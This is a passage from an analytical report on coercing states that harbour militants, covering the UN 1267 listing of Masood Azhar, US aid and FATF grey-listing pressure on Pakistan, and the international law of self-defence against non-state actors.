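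The study also holds that the United States was still seeking Gaddafi's overthrow until 1998, whereas Jentleson and Whytock date the end of that policy to 1991, when President George H. W. Bush suspended covert efforts to remove him. If they are right, the United States failed for several years to convince Gaddafi that it no longer sought his overthrow, although it had chances to tell him. Early in 1992, for example, Libya approached the former senator Gary Hart to open talks, but the State Department told Hart that there would be no discussions until Libya turned over the bombers.

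Neither the sanctions nor the assurances would have been enough alone. The sanctions gave Libya a reason to bargain, and the 1998 terms made it safe enough for Gaddafi to make a deal. The United States and Britain might have gotten the suspects several years earlier if they had taken up his offer in 1994, though nobody can know whether he would have handed them over.

A trial in a neutral country, like the one at Camp Zeist in the Netherlands, would have been harder to arrange for bin Laden, even if Washington had not insisted on an American court. The Taliban would have needed to want trade and recognition as much as Gaddafi did, and to be able to hand bin Laden over. He had armed followers who could have resisted, which Megrahi and Fhimah did not.

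## Seeking a United Nations terrorist listing: Masood Azhar and China's holds

No permanent member of the Security Council vetoed the sanctions against Libya, but Pakistan has had stronger protection. India first tried in 2009 to put Masood Azhar, the founder of Jaish-e-Mohammed, on the UN's terrorist list. China blocked that attempt and the next two, and allowed the listing only in May 2019.

A listing is a mild measure because it penalises the sheltered actor and not the host. It appeals to a coercing state because it legally obliges every government, including the host's, to act on one government's accusation.

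### How a name gets onto the list

Diplomats call the body that keeps the list the 1267 Committee, after the resolution that imposed sanctions on the Taliban in 1999. Its list now covers al-Qaeda, Islamic State, and people and groups associated with them. All fifteen Security Council members sit on the committee, which normally meets in private and decides by consensus. The UN Security Council's *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023) set out the procedure:

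1. Any UN member can propose a name. The guidelines ask it to approach the person's home state for information first, if possible.
2. The proposing state submits a "statement of case" showing that the person is associated with al-Qaeda or Islamic State. It can rely on intelligence, court records, published information or the person's own admissions. It does not need a criminal charge or conviction, because the purpose of the sanctions is preventive.
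3. Committee members have ten full working days to object, or fewer in an emergency. If nobody responds, the name goes on the list.
4. A member that wants more time can place a hold, and must give a reason. The hold can last six months, and the committee can add up to three more in extraordinary circumstances.
5. When the time runs out, the name goes on the list unless a member objects. One objection is enough to block it.

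A hold delays a proposal and an objection blocks it, although newspapers often use the words interchangeably. One member can hold a proposal for more than nine months and then defeat it by objecting on the last day. A hold lapses when the member that placed it leaves the Council, so elected members, who serve for two years, face a limit that the five permanent members do not.

If the committee cannot agree, a member can take the name to the full Security Council. A resolution there needs nine votes and no veto, according to NDTV's *New move by US to blacklist JeM's Masood Azhar at UN*. A permanent member can still block the listing there, but only with a public veto.

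### What a listing requires

A listing brings an asset freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. States must freeze the person's money and property and stop anyone under their jurisdiction from giving him more. They must refuse him entry or transit, and keep weapons and military training from reaching him. The committee can allow exemptions, such as for basic living expenses.

A listing does not require the host state to arrest, try or extradite the person, or to close his camps. The travel ban does not require a state to expel its own nationals, so Azhar, who is Pakistani, could lawfully stay in Pakistan. Of the demands a coercing state might make, a listing is closest to a weak demand for restraint.

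### Ten years of holds

| Year | Trigger | Sponsors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | The Mumbai attacks of November 2008 | India | China placed a hold in April and refused to lift it |
| 2016 | The attack on India's Pathankot air base in January | India | China placed a hold, extended it and blocked the listing in December |
| 2017 | No new attack; a second attempt after Pathankot | United States, Britain, France | China placed a hold in February, extended it in August and blocked the listing in November |
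| 2019 | The Pulwama bombing in February | United States, Britain, France | China placed a hold in March; the committee listed Azhar on 1 May |

In 2009 China said it had too little information. According to a leaked US cable published by Dawn, a Chinese official told American diplomats that August that China had asked India for more on Azhar and two other men, and that India had replied that its submission was sufficient. The official was also frustrated by press reports that India had given Britain extra material. The cable gives only China's side, but if it is accurate, India missed an easy chance to test China's sincerity by supplying the evidence and seeing whether China lifted the hold.

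The Pathankot attack killed seven Indian soldiers. It came about a week after the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, made a surprise visit to Pakistan to improve relations, according to LSE's *Good terrorist, bad terrorist* (2017). India argued that it made no sense for the committee to have listed Jaish-e-Mohammed in 2001 but not its leader, Masood Azhar. China's UN ambassador replied that Azhar did not meet "the Council's requirements", according to NDTV's *Masood Azhar Doesn't Meet Criteria To Be Banned As Terrorist*. When China finally blocked the proposal, India said every other committee member had strongly backed it, The Hindu reported.

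Pakistan said it had found no evidence linking Azhar to Pathankot. Its foreign ministry called the Indian proposal "politically motivated" and "replete with frivolous information", according to Udayavani's *India's bid to ban JeM chief Masood Azhar 'politically motivated', says Pakistan* (2017). Even if Pakistan was right about the evidence, Azhar could still have qualified for listing, because the committee's test is association with al-Qaeda or Islamic State, not guilt for a particular attack. The committee had already listed the group that Azhar founded.

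In 2017 the United States, Britain and France took over as sponsors, which made it harder to dismiss the proposal as part of India's quarrel with Pakistan. China now objected that the committee had not reached a consensus. This was circular if, as India maintained, China was the only member withholding agreement. That September, while its hold was in force, China had joined the other BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa) in a declaration that expressed concern about violence by several groups, including Jaish-e-Mohammed, which Azhar led, as The Wire noted.

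### Why the fourth attempt succeeded

In February 2019, a suicide bomber killed at least 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and Jaish-e-Mohammed claimed the attack. The three Western sponsors again proposed listing Azhar. China placed another hold on 13 March, so the attack alone had not changed its position.

Two weeks later the United States sent the full Security Council a draft resolution to sanction Azhar, written with British and French support. China protested that a hold was "completely different from a veto" and had many precedents. It accused the United States of undermining the committee's authority, according to The Express Tribune's *China calls for 'comprehensive, thorough' assessment before blacklisting Masood Azhar* (2019). China's procedural complaint was reasonable, because the guidelines let a member go to the Council after further consultations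 have failed, and this hold was only two weeks old. But China had been considering Azhar's case on and off for ten years.

An Indian official told ThePrint that the threat of an open debate was decisive because it persuaded China that it would be isolated. Fourteen countries, including Bangladesh, Bhutan and the Maldives, had also backed the listing. The official had an interest in presenting the result as a diplomatic success, but the timing supports the claim, since China gave way five weeks after the United States circulated its draft.

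The sponsors made concessions too. They had wanted China to decide by 23 April but gave it another week. Dawn (2019) reported that they also removed every reference to Pulwama, the uprising in Kashmir and Pakistani institutions. China then said it had studied the revised material and had no objection.

The UN Security Council's published reasons for the listing, in *Mohammed Masood Azhar Alvi* (2019), cite Azhar's support for Jaish-e-Mohammed, which was already publicly known in 2009. The confidential file may have contained something new, but a lack of evidence was probably not the main obstacle to listing him earlier.

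Pakistan and India explained the listing differently. *Listing of Maulana Masood Azhar* (2019), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, attributes it to the removal of "politically motivated attempts" to link Azhar with Pulwama and with what Pakistan regards as a legitimate Kashmiri struggle for self-determination. India insisted that Pulwama led to the listing, even though the text of the listing did not mention Pulwama, according to Dawn's *India insists Pulwama led to JeM chief's terror listing*.

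These explanations are compatible. The bombing and the draft resolution made it more embarrassing for China to go on protecting Azhar, and the new wording let China stop without endorsing an accusation against Pakistan. The wording helped both Pakistan and China save face, much as Britain and the United States had helped Libya do by agreeing to the court at Camp Zeist. Nobody knows whether the same wording would have satisfied China in 2016, without the threat of a public vote.

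### What the listing changed in Pakistan

Pakistan had already listed Azhar under its own Anti-Terrorism Act in 2005. In March 2019, while the UN listing was still in dispute, it issued an order giving officials a legal basis for freezing the property of anyone the UN designates. Once the UN listed Azhar, the order applied to him, and Pakistan promised to enforce the sanctions fully. The United States could then ask for "further and sustained actions" by citing a duty that Pakistan had publicly accepted.

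The listing did not mention the Pakistani state's relationship with Jaish-e-Mohammed, which was the point India most wanted to establish. It was also unlikely to disable the group, which had already been on the UN list for more than 17 years when it claimed the Pulwama bombing. Many commentators therefore called Azhar's listing symbolic, but Firstpost's *Masood Azhar's blacklisting by UN is huge diplomatic coup* rejects that view.

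An earlier case supports the sceptics. At Pakistan's request, China held up the listing of Jamaat-ud-Dawa, a front for the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, until the Mumbai attacks. The committee listed it in December 2008, and Pakistan acquiesced. Eight months later a US State Department cable, reported by The Hindu, described the organisation as still operating in several places and openly raising money. American officials could not tell what, if anything, Pakistan had done to freeze its assets.

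The 1267 Committee has no police or bank inspectors, so it relies on each government to enforce a listing. A listing is more useful to a coercing state if it can penalize governments that fail to enforce it. Pakistan, for example, issued its freezing order to satisfy the FATF, not the committee.

### Disputed listings from 2022 to 2026

China kept placing holds after the embarrassment of 2019. In June 2022 it delayed, at the last moment, a joint American and Indian proposal to list Abdul Rehman Makki, a senior figure in Lashkar-e-Taiba. The committee listed him in January 2023. In August 2022 China also placed a hold on listing Abdul Rauf Azhar, Masood Azhar's brother, according to The Week's *China puts hold on proposal by US and India* (2022). Macau Daily Times' *China blocks UN sanctions on Pakistani extremist leader* reports that he was the deputy chief of Jaish-e-Mohammed and that India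 accuses him of involvement in the 1999 hijacking of an Indian airliner and in the Pathankot attack.

The roles were reversed in 2026, when Pakistan and China asked the committee to list the Balochistan Liberation Army (BLA) and its suicide squad, the Majeed Brigade. The BLA is a separatist group that fights the Pakistani state and has killed Chinese citizens. The United States, Britain and France blocked the request in June. They argued that the list was for al-Qaeda, Islamic State and their affiliates, not for regional organisations, according to The Express Tribune's *China renews UNSC push to sanction BLA, Majeed Brigade* (2026). In November China asked again and urged members to "set aside political considerations", much as India used to urge China.

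The Western governments have the better argument under the guidelines. Azhar led a group that the committee had already tied to al-Qaeda, whereas the United States says there is too little evidence to tie the BLA to al-Qaeda, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *पाकिस्तान-चीन को UN में बड़ा झटका* (2026). Still, Pakistan can fairly point out that Washington put the BLA on its own terrorist list in 2019. The Radio Pakistan report *Pakistan calls for reforms in UNSC's counter-terrorism architecture* (2026) describes Pakistan's response at the UN that November.

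The dispute also shows a limit of the 1267 list, which excludes groups with no link to al-Qaeda or Islamic State, however many people they have killed. To sanction a sheltered actor without such a link, a coercing state would normally need the Security Council to create a new set of sanctions, which any permanent member could veto.

### Getting past a protector

One permanent member can delay a listing for years with little consequence for itself because the committee works in private, a hold sounds like a request for more time, and the sponsors have to start again after a block. India's public complaints in 2016 and 2017 did not change this. The threat of a public vote seems to have worked, because China would have had to protect the founder of a group that had recently claimed responsibility for a massacre.

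That threat works only if the protector cares about its reputation and the sponsors have enough votes to isolate the protector. If the protector vetoes the resolution anyway, the sponsors have used their strongest move at the UN and the sheltered actor remains unlisted. Sponsors therefore do better to drop accusations that the listing rules do not require before they force a vote. For India, that meant giving up a UN finding about Pakistan's responsibility in order to get Azhar listed.

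## Applying financial pressure: Pakistan's safe havens, US aid and the FATF grey list

A coercing state can pay a host to act against a group and stop paying if the host doesn't act. It can also make the host's dealings with foreign banks and lenders more expensive until the host acts. The United States tried paying Pakistan from 2001 to 2018. The FATF, with strong American and Indian backing, pressured Pakistan through its access to finance from 2018 to 2022.

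### The havens after 2001

After the Taliban lost Kabul in 2001, many of their leaders regrouped in Pakistan. Their leadership council met in and around Quetta, near the southern part of the Afghan border. The Haqqani network was based further north, in the tribal district of North Waziristan, and sent suicide attackers to Kabul. Fighters could rest, recruit and raise money in Pakistan, where American and Afghan troops could not normally follow them. Pakistan denied sheltering them and pointed out that it had millions of Afghan refugees and a long, mountainous border. But in May 2016 an American drone killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in Pakistan's Balochistan province, where he had been travelling with a Pakistani passport.

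The groups that attacked India were Pakistani and more deeply rooted in the country. Lashkar-e-Taiba and Jaish-e-Mohammed had their headquarters in Punjab, the most populous province, and ran seminaries and charities there. Pakistan banned both in January 2002, but they kept operating under other names. Lashkar-e-Taiba's gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in November 2008.

### Seven demands and $33 billion

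On 13 September 2001 Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, gave the head of Pakistan's intelligence service a list of seven demands. According to the cables published by the National Security Archive, Pakistan had to:

1. stop al-Qaeda members at the border, intercept arms shipments and end all logistical support for bin Laden;
2. let American aircraft fly over and land;
3. give American and allied personnel access to bases, ports and border areas as needed;
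4. share intelligence;
5. keep condemning the attacks in public;
6. cut off fuel, supplies and recruits to the Taliban;
7. break with the Taliban and help destroy bin Laden's network, if the evidence implicated him and the Taliban went on harbouring him.

President Musharraf accepted all seven demands the next day without conditions. This was remarkably quick for compellence, but the United States had designed the demands for a war in Afghanistan. None specified what Pakistan should do with Taliban leaders who lost that war and crossed the border, and none mentioned the groups that attacked India.

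The United States then lifted sanctions and, between the financial years 2002 and 2018, provided Pakistan with more than $33 billion. About $14.6 billion of this was Coalition Support Funds, which reimbursed Pakistan for its own operations and its support of American ones. The rest was economic and military aid. In 2009, for example, Congress authorised $7.5 billion in civilian aid over five years.

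Pakistan helped the United States a great deal against al-Qaeda. It arrested hundreds of suspects, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the main planner of the 11 September attacks, whom it caught in 2003 and handed over. It did far less against the Afghan Taliban. It arrested their deputy leader, Abdul Ghani Baradar, in 2010, but some officials thought it did so because he was talking to the Afghan government without Pakistan's permission.

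The reimbursements were a poor way to change this, because the Pakistani army could claim the cost of keeping troops near the border whether or not those troops acted against the Haqqanis. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, also found that the Pentagon had paid large claims without enough documents to verify them.

Congress later tied part of the money to action against the Haqqani network. The Pentagon refused to certify that Pakistan had done enough, and withheld $300 million in 2016 and $50 million in 2017. On 4 January 2018, three days after President Trump accused Pakistan of "lies & deceit", his administration suspended most security assistance but continued civilian aid. Officials estimated that the suspension could affect up to $2 billion.

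The suspension had modest effects at best. Pakistan released Baradar that October, but the United States had asked for his release because it wanted to talk to the Taliban, whose negotiators he went on to lead. Pakistan did not expel the Taliban's leaders, and in August 2021 they retook Kabul. By 2018 American payments had fallen well below their peak of around 2010, so Pakistan had less to lose. China was also financing a programme of roads and power stations worth some $62 billion.

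### Why payment bought only part of what Washington wanted

Pakistan gave up the militants it valued least. Al-Qaeda's Arab leaders were of little use to it, but the Afghan Taliban were a possible future government of Afghanistan. In September 2001 Musharraf told the American ambassador that "Islamabad wants a friendly government in Kabul". Pakistani generals feared that an unfriendly one would side with India, and they expected the Americans to leave eventually. Groups that fought in Kashmir let Pakistan put pressure on India's much larger army with few resources. In the model of the host's choice, B was low for al-Qaeda and high for the others.

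The US threat to stop paying was also weak, because a state that depends on a host's roads to fight a war cannot easily convince the host that it will cut off aid. Many of the supplies for NATO troops in Afghanistan came through Pakistani ports and roads. Pakistan closed these routes for seven months after an American air strike killed 24 Pakistani soldiers at the border in November 2011.

Acting against militants was also dangerous. Bukhari, Haq and Shakoori (2021), three Pakistani lawyers, say that terrorism has killed more than 80,000 civilians and security personnel since 2001 and cost the country more than $118 billion. Their death toll is probably too high, because Brown University's Costs of War project counts about 67,000 deaths in Pakistan up to 2021, and around half of those were militants. The Pakistani Taliban, a movement separate from the Afghan Taliban and at war with the Pakistani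 state, carried out much of the killing, including the murder of more than 130 schoolchildren in Peshawar in December 2014. The army fought the Pakistani Taliban hard but left the Afghan Taliban largely alone. A general could reasonably worry that attacking every group at once would push the others into joining the revolt.

Some American critics thought Pakistan kept the militant threat going because the US was paying it to fight militants. The reimbursements created that incentive, but Pakistan's own losses make it hard to believe that money was the main motive.

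### How the FATF puts a country on the grey list

The FATF has about 40 members, including the United States, China and India. Pakistan is not one of them, but it has belonged to the associated Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG) since 2000, as the State Bank of Pakistan explains. A listing normally follows these steps:

1. Officials from other governments carry out a peer review, called a mutual evaluation. They compare the country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations and, since 2013, also rate how well the system works in practice.
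2. If the results are poor, the FATF examines the country more closely and identifies the most serious gaps. Members can also nominate a country because of a specific threat.
3. The country agrees an action plan with deadlines, and its government makes a high-level political commitment to carry it out.
4. The FATF publishes the country's name and reviews its progress three times a year, usually in February, June and October.
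5. Once the country has largely completed the plan, inspectors visit. If they are satisfied, the FATF removes it from the list.

The FATF may blacklist countries that do not cooperate, and it tells its members to take countermeasures against blacklisted countries. Only Iran and North Korea were on the blacklist in early 2021.

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, and the damage comes from how banks and investors respond. A foreign bank has to check customers in a listed country more carefully. If the bank does little business there, it may decide that the checks cost more than the customers bring in and close their accounts, a practice called de-risking. Investors may treat the list as a quick guide to risk and move their money elsewhere. The coercing states therefore do not have to fund or enforce a penalty themselves, but they cannot control how severe the damage is.

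### Pakistan's 34 items

Pakistan had been on the grey list twice before, from 2008 and again from 2012 to 2015. In February 2018, weeks after the aid suspension, the FATF passed a motion to list it again. The Wilson Center's *Now That It's Headed to the Grey List* cites the Pakistani journalist Khurram Husain as saying that Pakistan could no longer prevent the listing, which would take effect once the FATF approved an action plan in June. Even China and Saudi Arabia did not oppose the listing, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank.

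The plan had 27 items, all on terrorist financing. Pakistan missed a deadline in January 2019, and in February the FATF found that it did not properly understand the financing risks from eight sources, including Lashkar-e-Taiba, Jaish-e-Mohammed, the Haqqani network and people linked to the Taliban, as the Daily Times reported. Pakistan missed another deadline in May. According to a report reproduced by SATP, an Indian database on terrorism, the FATF told Pakistan in June to finish the plan by October or face an unspecified "next step", most obviously the blacklist.

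| FATF meeting | Items largely completed |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5 of 27 |
| February 2020 | 14 of 27 |
| October 2020 | 21 of 27 |
| February 2021 | 24 of 27 |
| June 2021 | 26 of 27; the FATF adds 7 more |
| October 2021 | 30 of 34 |
| October 2022 | 34 of 34; Pakistan leaves the list |

Pakistan dealt with many of the legal and administrative items first. It amended its anti-terrorism and money-laundering laws, froze funds and shut down charities suspected of links to militants. Asia Times lists three items still open in February 2021, all concerning enforcement. Pakistan had to prosecute those acting for UN-listed people and groups, give convicted financiers sentences severe enough to deter others, and enforce financial sanctions against those on the UN list.

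By June 2021 only one of the original items was left. It concerned the investigation and prosecution of "senior leaders and commanders of UN designated terror groups", in the words of the FATF's president, quoted in The News International's *FATF keeps Pakistan on 'increased monitoring' list*. The seven extra items mainly concerned money laundering and came from a peer review that the APG published in 2019.

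Pakistani courts had already begun to convict well-known men. In February 2020 a court sentenced Hafiz Saeed, Lashkar-e-Taiba's founder, to five and a half years for terrorist financing. He later received much longer sentences, including 31 years in April 2022. Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, the group's operations chief, got five years in January 2021. Sajid Mir's conviction was the most telling. The United States and India accuse him of directing the Mumbai attackers by telephone, and Pakistani officials had previously suggested that he was dead. In 2022 it emerged that a Pakistani court had sentenced him to more than 15 years for terrorist financing, shortly before the FATF decided whether to send inspectors.

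Masood Azhar never stood trial. A Pakistani court issued a warrant for him in 2021, and Pakistan said he had gone to Afghanistan.

In October 2022 FATF (2022) confirmed that Pakistan had met its commitments under both plans and was no longer under increased monitoring.

### What the listing cost

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) compared capital inflows from 2000 to 2017 across 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, 28 of which the FATF had grey-listed. Listed countries tend to have other troubles that could also affect inflows, so they used lasso, a machine-learning method, to select the control variables that mattered from 2,842 candidates, such as interest rates and credit ratings. They found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP around a listing, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4.6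 to 10.5 per cent.

The direction of that result is more reliable than its size. Grey-listings made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations, and the estimate falls to 4.8 per cent if the study counts one quarter on either side of the announcement and rises to 8.2 per cent if it counts four. The estimate also measures capital flows rather than lost output, as a share of a single quarter's GDP. Pakistan's economy produced roughly $300 billion a year at the time, so an average fall would have reduced inflows by nearly $6 billion per quarter. Yet foreign investment in Pakistan came to only about $5 billion in all of 2018, the best year of that decade. Inflows also include loans, so the comparison is loose, but the average can't be applied to Pakistan without adjustment.

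Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimate a smaller effect in a newer study, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank. They used similar methods, also looked for a sudden drop at the moment of listing, and estimate that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also found that countries recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after leaving the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. This matters for coercion because a host that complies still bears part of the penalty.

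The number that Pakistanis usually quote is $38 billion. It comes from a 2021 paper by the economist Naafey Sardar for Tabadlab, an Islamabad think tank. Sardar used the synthetic control method, which combines several similar countries into an imaginary Pakistan that the FATF never listed. The gap between the real economy and the imaginary one is the estimated cost. Business Recorder's *How much FATF grey-listing cost Pakistan’s economy?* gives the breakdown:

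| Period | Estimated loss of GDP |
|---|---|
| 2008 | $3.76 billion |
| 2009–2011 | $10 billion |
| 2012–2015 | $13.43 billion |
| 2016 | $1.54 billion |
| 2017–2018 | Small gains |
| 2019 | $10.31 billion |

The total therefore covers three listings over twelve years, but people often misquote it as the cost of the last one. A contributor to South Asian Voices, for example, described it as the cost "since 2018". In Sardar's figures, which end in 2019, only that year's $10.31 billion clearly belongs to the last listing.

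Sardar told Asia Times that the findings were "indisputable", but Bukhari and colleagues challenged them at length. Their best argument is that much else went wrong in Pakistan in the same years. Energy shortages alone may have cost up to 4 per cent of GDP, and in 2019 the government was devaluing the currency and raising import duties. India and Bangladesh, two of the countries used to construct the imaginary Pakistan, were growing quickly for unrelated reasons. Because the comparison countries did not have the same shocks, the method attributes the resulting divergence to the FATF.

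Their objection that the comparison countries were also high-risk places for banks is weaker, because a good comparison should resemble Pakistan. A bigger problem is that the FATF had listed some of those countries too. Kida and Paetzold count Bangladesh, Nepal and Tajikistan among the grey-listed countries. Including grey-listed countries in the comparison would tend to make Sardar's estimate too low.

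The breakdown of the estimated loss also looks more like a general slump than the effect of grey-listing. If grey-listing works by frightening foreign banks and investors, the damage should appear first in investment and trade. Sardar's paper attributes only $3.6 billion of the loss to foreign direct investment and $4.5 billion to exports, and most of the rest to household and government consumption. The listing probably cost Pakistan billions of dollars, but the evidence does not support the estimate of $38 billion.

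The effect on official loans is also disputed. The Basel Institute on Governance reports that leaving the grey list was one of the IMF's conditions for a $6 billion bailout. The condition cannot have been strict, because the IMF approved the programme in 2019 and was still paying out in August 2022, while Pakistan was on the list. Bukhari and colleagues found no case of a lender refusing Pakistan because of the listing.

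Pakistan's leaders nonetheless believed the cost was high. In 2019 the foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, put it at $10 billion a year. Coercion depends more on what the host state's rulers believe the cost to be than on econometric estimates of it.

### What changed in Pakistan

The grey list led Pakistan to imprison men it had not imprisoned in response to American money or Indian protests. A commentary from CASS, a Pakistani think tank, concedes that the country would not have reformed its financial controls without such severe pressure. It probably helped that the demands were written down and countable, that Pakistan could meet them in stages, and that it knew what would get it off the list. It probably also helped that the government could describe the work as financial reform instead of surrender to India.

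But the FATF asked for much less than the United States or India wanted. A country can complete all 34 items without closing a training camp or expelling a single Taliban leader. The Taliban won their war while Pakistan was on the list, operating partly from havens there. The FATF assesses whether a country has a working system for stopping terrorist financing. A group can survive such a system because a shooting by a few gunmen costs very little, and others can run the group while its founder is in prison.

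Violence in Indian-administered Kashmir fell after 2018, but India sent in many more troops in 2019 and the two armies renewed a ceasefire in 2021, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from financial pressure. Indian officials say the groups have only changed their public identities again. *India to corner Pakistan at FATF with evidence of terrorists roaming freely* (Nanjappa, 2026) reports their allegations that a political party, the Pakistan Markazi Muslim League, is a front for Lashkar-e-Taiba and that Lashkar-e-Taiba's deputy leader appears openly at public events. These claims come from one side, but Jamaat-ud-Dawa is a precedent for such a front.

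### India's campaign to relist Pakistan

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba and Pakistan, which denied involvement. In May India carried out air and missile strikes, and it also began campaigning to put Pakistan back on the grey list. In June 2025 the FATF condemned the attack and said it could not have happened without money and the means to move funds, but did not relist Pakistan.

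India tried again in 2026. In June, Deshbandhu (2026), a Hindi-language newspaper, reported that India was preparing evidence for the October meeting. By then India had chosen Masood Azhar as its main example. Its case rested on the Taliban government's recent denial that Azhar was in Afghanistan, according to Hindustan Times' *India set to corner Pakistan on Masood Azhar issue at FATF meet* (2026). If the denial was true, Pakistan's claim that he was there was a false excuse. But the same report cited people who believed that Azhar had recently been in Kabul and two eastern Afghan provinces, which would make Pakistan's account at least partly true.

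India raised Azhar at the meeting. Afterwards the FATF's chief said Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing, as Hindustan Times' *FATF chief* (2026) reported on 31 October. The campaign had not put Pakistan back on the grey list.

The threat of relisting still has some effect in Pakistan. *India's FATF play and Pakistan's institutional answer* (Ahmed, 2026) urged the government to respond to India with better documentation and cleaner institutions. Pakistan is more likely to return to the list because of a poor result in the FATF's new round of peer reviews than because of Indian lobbying. The reviews began in late 2025 and give more weight to whether controls work in practice.

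### Is the FATF a political tool?

*The sustainability of the international AML regime* (2023), an interview study of Pakistani financial institutions and their regulators, found that they considered the FATF's treatment of their country lopsided and politically motivated. The timing of the 2018 motion to grey-list Pakistan supports this view, as does a 2021 remark by India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, who told party colleagues that Pakistan was on the list because of India. Critics elsewhere complain that the list consists mainly of poorer countries. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* found that only three of the places listed when it was written, Bulgaria, Monaco and the British Virgin Islands, were in the Global North.

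India's ambassador to the UN replied in June 2026 that the FATF's work is "technical, evidence-based", according to IANS's *India backs FATF, rebuts Pakistan's attacks on anti-terror financing body* (2026). That describes how the FATF treated Pakistan after listing it better than how Pakistan got onto the list, since governments chose when to nominate it and lobbied for votes. But the gaps were real, as the later convictions showed, and China, Pakistan's closest ally, let the listing go through. The FATF also listed Turkey in 2021 and the United Arab Emirates in 2022, although both were American partners. Above all, it removed Pakistan from the list in 2022 once Pakistan had completed the plan, while India was still complaining about terrorism.

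Pakistan's removal from the grey list gave other listed governments reason to believe that completing their plans would get them removed too. If India persuaded the FATF to relist Pakistan without a new review or clear evidence that Pakistan had abandoned its reforms, the next government on the list would have less reason to finish its plan.

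## Deciding whether force without consent is lawful

When financial pressure and other milder measures fail, a government may consider a raid, a missile strike or an invasion. A separate set of rules governs the use of force, and a host state's failure to control its territory does not by itself make force lawful.

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. The ban covers threats too, so an ultimatum backed by force is lawful only if the force would be. A government lawyer would check three possible grounds for acting on another state's territory:

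1. Has the host consented?
2. Has the Security Council authorised force under Chapter VII of the Charter?
3. Is the state acting in self-defence under Article 51?

In 2014 Iraq asked for help against Islamic State, so foreign strikes in Iraq rested on its consent. Syria gave no such consent. In November 2015 the Security Council called for "all necessary measures" against the group in both countries, provided they complied with international law. Gill and Tibori-Szabó (2019), in *Twelve Key Questions on Self-Defense against Non-State Actors*, conclude that this did not authorise force, so the strikes in Syria had to qualify as self-defence to be lawful.

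### Armed attack, necessity and the *Caroline*

Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice reserved "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Gill and Tibori-Szabó favour a low threshold, which excludes only force that causes no deaths and no significant damage or disruption. The Court has also seemed to accept that a series of smaller incidents by the same attacker can add up to an armed attack.

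The defending state must then meet two conditions. Necessity means that no measure short of force, such as arrests by the host's police, would stop the attack. Proportionality limits the force to what is needed to halt the attack and prevent more from the same source, so force may not be used as punishment.

The classic statement of necessity comes from the *Caroline* dispute. In December 1837 British forces crossed from Canada into the United States, seized the *Caroline*, a steamboat that American sympathisers were using to supply Canadian rebels, and sent it over Niagara Falls. People died in the raid. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote in 1841 that only a "clear and absolute necessity" could justify such an act on the soil of a country at peace. The need had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

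Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, replied in 1842 that protests to the Americans had achieved nothing. According to Terranova's *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, he complained that an American militia regiment had looked on while shots came from an American island. His complaint is an early version of the argument that a host state was unwilling to act. The people supplying the rebels were private individuals, and neither government treated that as a bar to self-defence.

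Webster's words also support the common view that a state may use force to prevent an imminent attack. Lawyers disagree about how close the attack must be. Gill and Tibori-Szabó rule out force against an attack that merely might happen at some point.

### The restrictive view

On the restrictive view, a state may use force in self-defence only if the armed attack is attributable to another state. This view rests mainly on three rulings of the International Court of Justice:

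- In *Nicaragua* (1986), the Court held that sending armed bands across a border could be an armed attack, but that giving rebels weapons or logistical support was not.
- In its advisory opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory (2004), it described Article 51 as covering attacks by one state on another.
- In *Armed Activities* (2005), it rejected Uganda's claim of self-defence against the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because it could not attribute the attacks of rebels based there to the Congolese state.

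The last two rulings are less decisive than they look. In the wall opinion, the Court also relied on the threat coming from territory that Israel controlled. In *Armed Activities*, it declined to decide whether a state could respond to large-scale attacks by armed groups. Several of the Court's judges criticised its approach in each case. Still, more than 230 professors and researchers signed a statement in 2016 defending the restrictive view.

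The obvious objection to this view is that it leaves many victims with no lawful defence. *Self-Defence and Non-State Actors* (Tsagourias, 2025) gives the example of Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. The available evidence does not show that any state directed or controlled the attack, so on this view Israel had no right of self-defence in response.

Defenders of the restrictive view reply that a victim state can use diplomacy, extradition and police cooperation, or ask the Security Council to authorise force. They also fear, reasonably, that a wide exception would leave little of the ban on force. But these alternatives are weak if the host protects the group and a permanent member of the Council protects the host.

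### The unwilling or unable doctrine

Under the unwilling or unable doctrine, a victim state may use limited force against an armed group on the host state's territory if the host will not or cannot stop the group. The host's army and government are not targets. The American legal scholar Ashley Deeks made the best-known case for the doctrine in 2012. She traced it to the law of neutrality, which lets a country at war act against enemy forces on neutral soil if the neutral state fails to remove them. The analogy is imperfect because neutrality law governs wars between states.

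Critics say that too few states support the doctrine to make it customary law, which requires widespread and consistent practice. In October 2016 Deeks and Elena Chachko published a survey of governments' positions on the doctrine. Brunnée and Toope (2018) checked the survey in *Self-Defence against Non-State Actors* and counted far fewer supporting states.

| Count | Result |
|---|---|
| Chachko and Deeks | 10 states explicitly in favour, 3 implicitly, 9 ambiguous, 4 against |
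| Brunnée and Toope | 5 in favour: the United States, Israel, Australia and Turkey clearly, Britain ambiguously |

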